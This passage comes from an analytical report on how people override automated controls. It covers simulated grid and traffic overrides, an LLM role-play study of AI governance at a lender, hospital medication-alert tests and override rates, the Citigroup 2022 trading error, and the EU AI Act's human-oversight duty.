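During a shortage, the automated system cut 49.72 megawatt-hours (MWh) from protected customers and 26.78 MWh from the others. Relative to demand, the cuts to protected customers were 5.61 times those to other customers, above the suggested limit of 1.2. These numbers imply that protected customers accounted for about a quarter of demand but took 65% of the cuts. The override reduced their share of the cuts to 19% and the ratio to 0.69. The total cut stayed the same, so other customers lost 62.29 MWh instead of 26.78.

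In a community centre, an override spared older visitors two hours of cold but used an extra 77 kilowatt-hours. At traffic lights, an override reduced the median pedestrian wait from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds and added 6.0 seconds to the average vehicle delay.

These benefits depend on the override happening every time it is needed. In the simulated power and traffic systems, the software switched to the fallback as soon as a measure crossed its limit. In the community centre, the simulation assumed that staff would report that people were still in the building. None of the simulations included people who failed to intervene because they were too busy, feared blame or did not know they had the right to.

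Each of the three simulations also began with a system that treated people badly. For example, the heating system turned itself down at 20:00 although the older visitors stayed until 22:00. In the notation used for the loan desk, p was 1, because every override corrected a real problem. The simulations therefore give an idea of c1, the gain from a correct override, but no information about p or c2, the loss from a mistaken one. A city would need to know both to judge whether the right to override did more good than harm. Mushkani presents the results as relative effects in synthetic data, not as forecasts for any real city.

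### A language model plays the staff

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to how organisations can govern, identify, measure and manage the risks of AI. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) tested what staff at a consumer lender might do with the framework by having GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, play all the roles. A language model also scored the answers.

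Each prompt combined three things:

- a role, which was senior executive, executive of a business line, middle manager or owner of the AI system
- an AI system, which was either a model that scores loan applications or a language-model assistant for underwriters
- a problem, which was a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, or staff relying too heavily on the system as its use drifted from the plan

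This made 24 combinations, and five answers to each gave 120 in total.

The scorer judged whether each answer created "governance value", meaning it improved the organisation's ability to notice, decide on or correct problems. The scorer then judged whether the answer would plausibly reduce the risk.

| Role | Answers with full governance value |
|---|---|
| Senior executive | 30 of 30 |
| Executive of a business line | 18 of 30 |
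| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| Owner of the AI system | 3 of 30 |

All 120 answers got full marks for understanding the role, but only 22 got full marks for reducing risk. Seventeen of those 22 were about the scoring model and five were about the assistant. None of the 20 answers about overreliance on the assistant got full marks for reducing risk.

Simons and Broniatowski attribute the differences between roles to authority. The people closest to a system may be the first to see underwriters copying its reasoning, but they often cannot pause the system or change how the underwriters work. If this plausible explanation is right, any arrangement that relies on frontline staff to report problems has a serious weakness.

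The test is weak evidence, however. An answer got full marks only if the warning reached someone with the power to act, which gave the simulated executives an advantage from the start. GPT-5.5 may also have been repeating common ideas about what middle managers can do. Five answers to one prompt are five samples from the same model, so the very small p-values show that the model answered consistently, not that real lenders would behave that way.

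The test also cannot show whether the framework helped, because every prompt told the model to use it.

Simons and Broniatowski describe the scoring as a way to build theory and want to repeat the test with real people. They also note that the simulated staff were unusually well informed about who could decide what. A lender could try one of the study's scenarios in practice by having the owner of an AI system report overreliance and timing how long anyone with authority takes to respond.

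### What a pass covers

When a control passes a scenario, the tester knows that this version of the control gave the required response to those inputs. If the control follows fixed rules and the test captured everything that affects its response, it will respond the same way until someone changes the software or its settings. The bank can therefore keep its scenarios and rerun them after every update. A control that uses a language model may respond differently to the same inputs, so the bank would have to run each scenario several times.

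A failure can be more informative than a pass, because one failure is enough to show a defect. A single ZTGuard scenario showed that the procedure could refuse an intruder without leaving a record. The nine other guard failures did not show this, so the procedure would have looked better than it was if Agbedo and Qu had left that scenario out.

Passing a set of scenarios does not show that other cases are safe. Suppose a control passes all 36 scenarios drawn at random from real cases. If it failed in 8% of real cases, its chance of passing all 36 would be 0.92³⁶, or about 5%. The tester could therefore be fairly confident that the true failure rate was below 8%. To lower that limit to 1%, the control would have to pass about 300 scenarios without a failure.

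Even the 8% limit does not apply to hand-picked scenarios, because the calculation assumes a random sample. A set full of difficult cases may make a control look worse than it would in ordinary use, and a set that leaves out a type of fault does not show how the control handles that fault. Hazard analysis can reduce these gaps but not remove them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) points out that different analysts working from the same material would probably produce different sets of hazards.

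Running invented loans through the bank's fraud check measures d, the share of bad loans that it flags. If the tester also scripts the underwriter's responses, the test cannot measure o, the share of those flags that staff dismiss, because the script determines it. A script that never dismisses a correct flag sets o to zero, however many scenarios the tester runs. A pass can therefore support a claim about the control's design effectiveness but not about its operating effectiveness.

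The bank could measure o by putting invented applications into the underwriters' normal queue, with payment disabled so that a wrong decision would cost the bank nothing. The underwriters would review them alongside real files, with the usual targets and interruptions. The result would apply only to those underwriters in those weeks, so the bank would have to repeat the exercise as staff changed and the warnings became familiar.

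## Medication alerts in hospitals

When a hospital doctor orders a drug on a computer, software checks the order and may warn of a danger, but the doctor can usually dismiss the warning and go ahead with the order. US hospitals have tested this software on fictional patients since 2008, and researchers have separately studied how clinicians respond to real warnings. Together, these tests and studies give rough values for d and o in the formula d(1 − o), where d is the share of dangerous cases that a control flags and o is the share of those flags that staff dismiss.

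Hospitals now score about 75% on the main test. But at one large teaching hospital, clinicians overrode almost three-quarters of the most common alerts, and about 40% of the overrides were inappropriate.

### How the software checks an order

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and her doctor orders the antibiotic Bactrim for an infection. Bactrim can strengthen the effect of warfarin and so cause bleeding. The hospital's software compares the new order with the drugs already in her record, finds a rule about this pair and shows an alert. The doctor can choose another antibiotic, or keep the order and test her blood more often.

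Hospitals usually buy their alert rules in a commercial database called a medication knowledge base. They can then adjust it, for example by choosing how severe a drug interaction must be, or how far a dose must exceed the recommended one, before a warning appears.

Basic checks mostly compare the order with a dose limit, the patient's allergies or her other drugs. Advanced checks mostly depend on her age, diagnoses or laboratory results. For example, *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes a kidney-function threshold of 50 millilitres per minute for metformin, a diabetes drug.

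An advanced check fails if the patient's record lacks the information it needs. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date, so the software may not warn about a drug that harms a fetus.

Ordering software can still prevent many errors. The *Factsheet* (2026) from the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates US hospitals on safety, cites a study at a Boston hospital in which errors fell from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days. The software also replaced free-form orders with structured ones, so warnings account for only part of the drop.

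### A test with fictional patients

The Leapfrog test follows the pattern of a scenario-based test, but it runs on each hospital's own working system:

1. The hospital downloads details of 10 to 14 fictional patients, including their ages, diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them into its record system as inpatients.
2. A clinician enters a set of drug orders for these patients. Many are unsafe, such as an order for ten times the proper dose of digoxin, a heart drug.
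3. The clinician writes down any advice, warning or block that appears.
4. The hospital reports these responses online and immediately receives a score, which is the percentage of orders that drew the correct response.

The designers took almost all of the unsafe orders from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The test now also includes harmless combinations that doctors often prescribe, such as the blood-pressure drugs captopril and hydrochlorothiazide. A hospital loses marks if its software warns about these combinations, so it cannot get a perfect score by warning about everything.

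Hospitals report their own results, so they could cheat. To discourage this, Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different test, sets a time limit and includes control orders that should produce no alert. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports that fewer than 1% of hospitals were disqualified each year for taking too long or reporting too many alerts on the control orders.

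In results from 2,314 hospitals between 2009 and 2018, the average score rose by almost 12 percentage points, but the gap between basic and advanced checks barely changed.

| Average score | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drug allergies | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drugs unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |

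The number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 to 1,812 over the period, so the averages cover different groups of hospitals. Participation was also voluntary. If hospitals that cared more about safety were more likely to take part, the national average would have been lower than these figures.

### Newer scores, and why hospitals differ

Co and colleagues put recent overall scores at about 75%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2018 score of 65.6%, because the test has since dropped allergy alerts, which almost every hospital got right, and reorganised other categories.

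The share of hospitals that meet Leapfrog's standard has risen faster, from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025, according to the Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026). To meet it, a hospital must enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders through the software and respond correctly to at least 60% of the test orders.

Under the scoring rules in the Leapfrog Group's *2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey* (2026), a hospital can also earn the top rating while missing a potentially fatal order, because the rating depends only on the overall percentage. The report to the hospital lists each such miss, so managers will learn more about the most urgent repairs from that list than from the rating.

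Much of the difference between hospitals comes from how they set up the software. Co and colleagues tested the Medi-Span knowledge base with every alert switched on. Two of them work for the company that sells it. The product scored 94%, while hospitals using it in 2018 averaged 65.7%. For drugs unsuitable for older patients, the product scored 100% and the hospitals averaged 22%.

A hospital should not necessarily aim for 94%, because this comparison scored only unsafe orders and did not penalize needless warnings. The comparison does show that many of the missing alerts were available. In 2024, 16 hospitals in one health system used the same record software and knowledge base, but their scores ranged from 26% to 89%.

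A test on the supplier's premises would have missed these differences. But the Leapfrog test can estimate only d, not o. It gives the same credit for a hard block as for a warning that a doctor could dismiss. The clinician who enters the test orders is also looking for warnings and has to write them down, which is very different from ordering drugs on a busy ward.

The score does seem to be related to real harm. Co and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the rate of preventable harm from drugs was 43% lower for every five-point increase in the score. If the score alone caused that difference, the rise from 53.9% to 65.6% would have cut such harm by almost three-quarters. That is hard to believe, and hospitals with better software probably also differ in staffing, training and pharmacy checks.

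### What clinicians do with real warnings

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate.

The share of overrides that were appropriate varied widely by type of alert. Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, reported that only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate for kidney-related substitution alerts and 26.4% for age-related ones. Both types depend on details about the patient, and hospitals did worse on advanced checks in the Leapfrog results. The software therefore tends to miss more dangers in areas where clinicians may also be more likely to dismiss a correct warning.

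Researchers judge whether an override was appropriate by examining the patient's record. In the kidney study, clinicians overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts. The researchers checked 289 of the overrides against written criteria and found that 29.4% were appropriate. Many of the appropriate overrides involved a temporary drop in kidney function, which the rule treated like a lasting one.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of these overrides appropriate. This result may not apply to clinicians who override less often. Among the inappropriate overrides, 28.5% exposed patients to a risk of sharp falls in blood pressure or serious low blood pressure, though this does not mean that those patients were injured.

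Wong and colleagues followed patients in intensive care to see what happened after clinicians overrode medication alerts. Two reviewers independently assessed 2,448 overridden alerts and judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), reports that Wong's study found 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

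These rates imply about 74 events after the 450 inappropriate overrides and 55 after the other 1,998. The inappropriate overrides were therefore fewer than a fifth of the total but accounted for more than half of the events. The counts include potential events, in which a patient could have been harmed but was not, so they overstate the number of injuries.

| Setting | Share of alerts overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
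|---|---|---|
| Inpatients at a teaching hospital | 73% | About 60% |
| Intensive care | Overrides only | 82% |
| Primary care, drug interactions | 60% | 68% |
| Outpatients, kidney alerts | 78% | 29% |

Inpatient and outpatient clinicians dismissed similar shares of their alerts, but the outpatient overrides were much less often appropriate.

High override rates also occur outside the United States. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched staff on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts.

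The reviewers' judgements are also imperfect, because the reviewers had more time than the clinicians but saw only the written record. A doctor may know from talking to a patient that she has taken the drug before without trouble, and an override based on that conversation could look careless in the record.

Logs can also make clinicians look more compliant than they are. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that many doctors cancelled an order after an alert and later entered it again. The study therefore counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

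### From a test score to actual protection

Although the override rate includes overrides of false alarms, the inpatient figures give a rough minimum for o. Out of 1,000 alerts, clinicians would override 733 and accept 267. If 40% of the overrides were inappropriate, they would have dismissed about 293 correct alerts.

If all 267 accepted alerts were also correct, there would have been 560 correct alerts, and clinicians would have dismissed 52% of them. The share would be higher if some of the accepted alerts were false alarms, so o is at least 0.52 on these figures.

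With the recent test score of 75% as d, the share of dangerous orders that the software stops is at most

0.75 × (1 − 0.52) = 0.36

This calculation is only illustrative, because its two inputs come from different hospitals and years. The test also used invented orders rather than a sample of real ones, and the 40% seems to cover more types of alert than the 73.3%. Even so, the calculation shows how a hospital could comfortably pass the test while its warnings stopped only about a third of dangerous orders.

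The figure is lower for kidney alerts, for which the same method puts o at 0.72 or more. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) reports an average score of 52.4% for orders that conflict with laboratory results, which include kidney tests. Multiplying 0.524 by 0.28 gives about 15%, again with inputs from different places.

When a doctor dismisses a correct alert, the patient may still be safe because a pharmacist catches the error or the doctor watches the patient closely. The formula measures how much protection the alert provides by itself.

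### Why clinicians dismiss relevant warnings

Alert fatigue occurs when warnings take so much time and attention that clinicians start dismissing relevant ones along with irrelevant ones. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* traces the term to "alarm fatigue", which researchers observed in aviation and nuclear work. Alert fatigue can affect anyone who sees many false alarms, including traders who click past warnings without reading them.

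Suppose 20 of every 1,000 drug orders are dangerous. The software flags 15 of these and 98 of the 980 safe orders, for a total of 113 alerts. Only 13% of the alerts are correct, so a doctor who dismisses every one will be right 87% of the time. Each correct dismissal makes the next one feel safer, and eventually the doctor stops reading the alerts.

If the software instead flagged 2% of the safe orders, it would produce about 35 alerts, and 43% would be correct. The value of d would stay at 75%, but the doctor would have a much better reason to read each alert.

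Switching on more alerts can therefore let more dangerous orders through. In the illustrative calculation, raising d from 0.75 to 0.94 would increase the share of dangerous orders stopped from 36% to 45% if o stayed the same. But if the extra alerts raised o from 0.52 to more than 0.62, that share would fall below 36%.

Several findings fit this account. In the kidney study, clinicians who saw 20 or fewer kidney alerts in three years overrode an average of 70% of them, while those who saw more overrode 90.5%. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites a study of allergy alerts in which the override rate was 86.3% and had increased over time. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode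 more alerts than those who received fewer than 10.

None of these comparisons randomly varied the number of alerts. Clinicians who see many kidney alerts may treat sicker patients for whom the drug is worth the risk. They may also know more about kidneys than their colleagues.

Frequent overrides can also be a reasonable response to poor alerts. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a September 2026 review, reports that hospital studies repeatedly find override rates above 90% for allergy alerts, and that prescribers judge most of those overrides appropriate.

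### Making a warning harder to dismiss

A hospital can require clinicians to type a reason before they override a serious alert. The July 2026 review reports that single-site studies have shown this is feasible, but a feasible requirement does not necessarily reduce harm to patients. A clinician in a hurry can type a few words and continue, much as Kentucky's judges could override a bail recommendation by writing "flight risk".

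The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are still useful to the people who maintain the rules. If doctors repeatedly write that a patient has already taken the drug safely, the hospital can change the rule to check for that.

A hospital can also use a hard block, but the Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) recommends one only for orders a patient should never receive. Its examples include injecting vincristine, a cancer drug, into the fluid around the spine, which can be fatal. For Bactrim taken with warfarin, it recommends an alert but not a block, because a doctor can manage the risk by monitoring the patient's blood and adjusting the warfarin dose.

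In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to either a nearly hard block on that pair of drugs or the usual practice. They then checked whether each clinician reordered the drug within 10 minutes.

Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the group with the block, compared with 13.5% of the 148 in the other group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two.

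The difference between the groups implies that the block prevented about 85 repeat orders, a very good result by the usual measure of success. But many of the patients involved might have taken both drugs without bleeding, so the trial cannot show whether the block prevented more harm than it caused. It does show that hospitals need to count delayed treatments as well as prevented orders, and that clinicians need a fast way to get a drug released in an emergency.

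Some hospitals remove dangerous choices from the order screen instead of warning doctors about them or blocking the order. Co and colleagues cite hospitals that let doctors order vincristine only as an injection or infusion into a vein. Doctors then have no alert to dismiss, and they lose no useful option because they never have a good reason to choose another route.

### Filtering alerts with machine learning

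Machine learning can reduce false alarms by using more facts about the patient than a fixed rule does. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, a 2025 study of the MedGuard system, reports that the system issued alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions (about 10,000) and that clinicians accepted 56.55% of the alerts.

That is a high acceptance rate, but the study had no comparison group. Some accepted alerts led doctors to add a missing diagnosis to the record instead of changing the drug. This makes the record more accurate and may improve later checks, but it doesn't mean the alert prevented an injury.

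Sheba Medical Center in Israel compared another system, MedAware, with its older rule-based alerts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reported in January 2026 that MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts, and that these were five times more clinically relevant and caused more than eight times as many prescribing changes.

If the last two figures are rates per alert, the totals are less impressive. With a hundredth as many alerts, MedAware would have produced about a twentieth as many relevant alerts and a twelfth as many prescribing changes. The hospital might still gain if the lost alerts were minor or if doctors had stopped reading them, but it would need to check which dangers no longer triggered a warning.

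The two kinds of system also find different problems. In a study at two academic medical centres in Boston, the centres' existing software would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts. Reviewers judged 79.7% of a random sample of the alerts clinically valid. A hospital could therefore use machine learning to find unusual orders and keep fixed rules for well-known dangers.

Allergy alerts are a promising target for improvement because many are false alarms. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, looks for evidence in the record that a patient has tolerated a drug. The September 2026 review describes a prototype called HELIOT that combines notes about past reactions with data on drug ingredients. It produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer real allergies than ordinary rules, but the researchers tested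 it on synthetic patients, so the result is not evidence of how doctors would respond.

Other systems learn from each prescriber's past responses and hide the alerts they are likely to dismiss. This will almost certainly reduce the override rate, because the hidden alerts are the ones most likely to be overridden, but it can also hide correct warnings. In the kidney study, such a system would have learned to hide kidney alerts because clinicians usually dismissed them, even though about 70% of the overrides the researchers checked were inappropriate. A hospital could instead train the filter on reviewers' judgements of past alerts. This would cost more, but the software would not learn to repeat the clinicians' mistakes.

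## The Citigroup trading error of May 2022

Two British regulators traced how dismissed warnings led to unintended share sales at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the American bank's broker-dealer in London. Hospital studies rarely trace a dismissed warning to the harm that followed. On 2 May 2022, a trader at the firm meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. A pop-up in PTE, the desk's order system, listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed every warning that the system allowed traders to dismiss. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

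The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave in markets, fined the firm £27,766,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms, fined it £33,880,000. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) set out the evidence and agree on nearly all the facts.

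### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client had asked the firm to sell futures on a global share index. The trader planned to sell a basket of European shares to offset part of the resulting risk. A spreadsheet tool for calculating such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into PTE.

Traders could enter the size of a basket in PTE either as a sum of money or as a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so PTE created 349 orders, one per stock, worth $444 billion in total.

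The trader checked the value before continuing, but a second fault had made the figure wrong. The field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so PTE used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and went ahead. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total.

### From the order screen to the exchanges

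The FCA's figures show how much of the basket got past each control.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in PTE stop | 58 | $248bn |
| PTE sends on | 291 | $196bn |
| CitiSmart, the electronic trading system, rejects | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading algorithm receives | 284 | $189bn |
| Controls in CitiSmart suspend during trading | 242 | $163bn |
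| No control suspends | 42 | $24.6bn |

PTE's hard blocks stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They applied to each stock separately, so they stopped more than half of the basket by value but let 291 of the 349 orders pass. The intended sale averaged about $166,000 per stock, so the $2 billion limit was roughly 12,000 times the average intended order.

The pop-up mixed 65 hard-block warnings with 646 soft ones. Most of the soft warnings concerned single orders above $50 million or above 30% of a stock's average daily trading volume. A soft block on baskets above $100 million also triggered, but without the price feed it could not give the basket's value. Its message, at the bottom of the list, read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override.

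A final confirmation then displayed the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

The algorithm divided each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, so the firm sold only $1.4 billion in just under 14 minutes. Meanwhile, four automatic controls suspended 242 orders. Most of the suspensions seem to have come from a limit on how fast orders arrived, regardless of their value. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by 15%, but it stopped only eight orders. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

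The published amounts differ partly because they were counted at different stages. The FCA's public summary (2024) said that controls blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through. The $255 billion combines $248 billion that PTE's hard blocks stopped with $7 billion in seven orders that CitiSmart rejected because of missing data and closed markets. Limits on size therefore stopped only the $248 billion.

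In the last step of the table, subtracting $163 billion from $189 billion leaves $26 billion, not $24.6 billion. Rounding could explain about $1 billion of the $1.4 billion gap. The gap also equals the amount sold, but the FCA does not say whether it left those shares out.

### The people who were watching

The team that normally monitored the firm's own orders was on leave. At 08:48, eight minutes before the order, it handed over to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. CitiSmart then produced 284 alerts within six seconds, each for an order above $25 million. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the monitoring screen showed that all the alerts came from one desk and one trader. The covering desk did not escalate them. When European markets fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out why.

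A second team monitored for disorderly markets, but its system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, so it followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error at 09:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. A risk screen showed a large and growing bet against European shares instead of the expected position. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after several attempts.

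Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. Both regulators say only that the fall coincided with the orders. The firm lost $48 million.

### Two blocks the firm already had

The FCA concluded that a hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. The firm's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The firm had never extended it to the version of PTE that London used.

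A second hard block, which rejected orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume, would also have stopped every order, but it applied only to orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. Orders that went through the algorithms were subject to the 30% soft block but no hard block.

The regulators also faulted the way PTE presented its warnings. The FCA called the pop-up "poorly designed" because traders could override all the soft blocks without scrolling through the list. The Prudential Regulation Authority objected that traders could easily click through it. Both treated this as a breach by the firm, which did not dispute the FCA's findings. A British firm therefore cannot assume that showing a warning meets its duty if traders can easily dismiss it unread.

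### Warnings before the error

The same trading desk had a smaller incident with the same kind of pop-up in November 2020. A software update had wrongly applied price limits to some of the firm's own trades. PTE correctly warned that it would send certain orders with a limit, but the trader closed the pop-up and continued, and the firm suffered a minor loss. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits, and alert fatigue develops under such conditions.

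Three months earlier, the firm's internal auditors had reported that nobody checked whether overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate. They warned that mistaken orders could "potentially cause market disruption". Their audit covered other desks that used the same system. In November 2020, a separate audit of the desk involved in the 2022 error had rated only 61% of its 31 controls effective. Staff operated 28 of the 31 by hand.

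The firm had other failures too. In May 2018, it bought shares for a client without making the matching sale in time, and lost $2.7 million. In May 2021, a faulty program sent more than a million orders for one stock to an exchange. A software bug had disabled the control against duplicate orders four months earlier, and the exchange noticed the problem before the firm did.

The Prudential Regulation Authority had also criticised the firm's controls repeatedly. In November 2020, it mentioned insufficient pre-trade checks, and it raised preventive controls again in January 2022, about three months before the error.

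The firm fixed most of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff identified between 2018 and 2022, and it regularly updated the regulator. A November 2020 audit found that its automated pre-trade checks and the monitoring of their alerts worked well in the electronic execution business. That may have been true of the desk's usual work for clients, but on 2 May the desk was covering for another team.

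### A careless trader or a badly designed control

The final confirmation is the best evidence that the trader was careless. It showed a single total, about 3,400 times the intended sale, without hundreds of other warnings around it. The trader had also overlooked the correct value elsewhere on the order screen. A more careful person could have stopped the order at either point.

The first pop-up supports the opposite view. The trader would have had to go through 40 screens to read all 711 lines, and the only warning about the whole basket gave no amount. Traders had learned that this pop-up often appeared for minor reasons. Because the price feed was down, the trader may have expected the pop-up even for a correct order.

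Forcing traders to scroll to the end would have been a weak remedy, since people can scroll through 40 screens without reading them. Putting the total in a short, separate message would probably work better, but the final confirmation already did roughly that, and it failed. By then the trader had seen a reassuring figure and dismissed one pop-up, and may have clicked "OK" out of habit, though the notices do not record what the trader was thinking.

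The Prudential Regulation Authority called the typing mistake the immediate cause but held that the firm's controls should have stopped the basket. This division of responsibility is more useful because a hard block would stop such an order whoever entered it, whereas retraining the trader would leave every colleague using the same screen.

### How high to set a hard block

A hard block can also stop a genuine order, and prices may move while the trader finds someone to release it. A sensible compromise is to use soft blocks for unusual sizes and hard blocks for sizes the desk would never intend. For baskets, New York's $4 billion limit was 40 times London's soft limit of $100 million, which left traders a wide range in which to use their judgement. The notices give no figure for how often the New York block stopped a genuine order, but the firm kept it for nine years.

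The London firm changed its limits within 11 days of the error:

| Control | On 2 May 2022 | By 13 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block on the whole basket | None | $4bn |
| Hard block on each order | $2bn | $250m |
| Hard block on share of average daily volume, for orders using the algorithms | None | 95% |
| Price movement that suspends trading in a stock | 15% | 5% |

The new limits would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but they might not stop every mistake of the same kind. If a trader who wanted to sell $500,000 of shares typed that figure into the box for units, the basket would be worth about $3.84 billion, just under the new limit. Its orders would average $11 million, far below the $250 million limit. The volume limit might stop some of them, but otherwise the firm would depend on the trader heeding a soft warning. None of the changes given dates in the notices concerns the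 pop-up.

A hard block also works only if traders cannot change the limit themselves. On a different Citigroup system, which produced price quotes, traders changed the maximum size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Of those changes, 31 raised the maximum.

### A test that would have exposed the gap

The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the firm had tested its controls one system at a time and had never followed an order through all the systems after someone mistakenly overrode a soft block. Neither regulator published such a test, so the one below is an illustration, and its results are inferences from the facts in the notices.

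The test uses copies of PTE and CitiSmart with London's actual settings and no connection to an exchange. The price feed is off. A script acts as the trader, overriding every soft warning and clicking "OK" on the confirmation.

| Input | Limits in force | Required response | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 million in the box for units | 2 May 2022 | No order leaves PTE | Fail: 291 orders leave |
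| 58 million in the box for units | 13 May 2022 | No order leaves PTE | Pass |
| $58 million in the box for money | 13 May 2022 | Every order goes through | Pass |
| 500,000 in the box for units | 13 May 2022 | No order leaves PTE | Uncertain: the basket is below $4bn |

The scripted trader dismisses every warning, which sets o, the share of correct warnings that staff dismiss, to one. This shows how much protection the hard blocks give by themselves. A script that heeded the warnings would have cancelled the basket at the first pop-up, and the firm would have recorded a pass. The test must also use London's settings, because New York's version would have passed.

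The firm would need a separate drill to test whether the monitoring desk would react, because a script cannot test that. It could send the 284 alerts without warning to whichever staff are covering on a holiday, and time how long they take to phone the trader. An email half an hour later would clearly be a failure, since the real order lost an average of about $3.5 million for each minute of selling.

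### What trading rules now require of testing

The main detailed rules are in RTS 6, a technical standard that applies in the EU and, in a British version, in the UK. Firms must test that an algorithm works with the exchange's systems and that it behaves properly in simulated and stressed markets. They must also assess their own compliance each year and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once.

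The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate pre-trade controls, but some used simulations that were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls. The review explained existing rules and added no new ones.

After the May 2022 crash, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, also announced a joint review with national regulators of firms' controls, including their use of hard and soft blocks (ESMA, 2024). Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that the review found most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but their practices often differed and were not always robust.

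ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gives firms and national regulators guidance based on that review. The law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explains that the briefing treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. According to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*, firms must also check the combined size of any order they split. This check addresses part of the weakness in London's $2 billion limit, which applied to each stock separately rather than to the total.

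Citigroup's algorithm worked as intended when it received orders for $189 billion of shares and began selling them gradually. The fault lay in the order system that fed it, so tests that concentrate on the algorithm could still miss an error like this one. The Prudential Regulation Authority requires trading systems to be "fully tested", and it found the firm in breach partly because the firm had not tested what happened downstream after a trader overrode a soft block.

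## The European Union's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act will require competent people to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring and lending. The overseers must be able to override the system, but the articles that create this duty include no test of whether they override it well. Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that such duties can leave the public worse off because they make flawed systems look safe.

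### What the provider and the user must do

The Act divides the duty between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. At the loan desk, the software company would be the provider and the bank would be the deployer.

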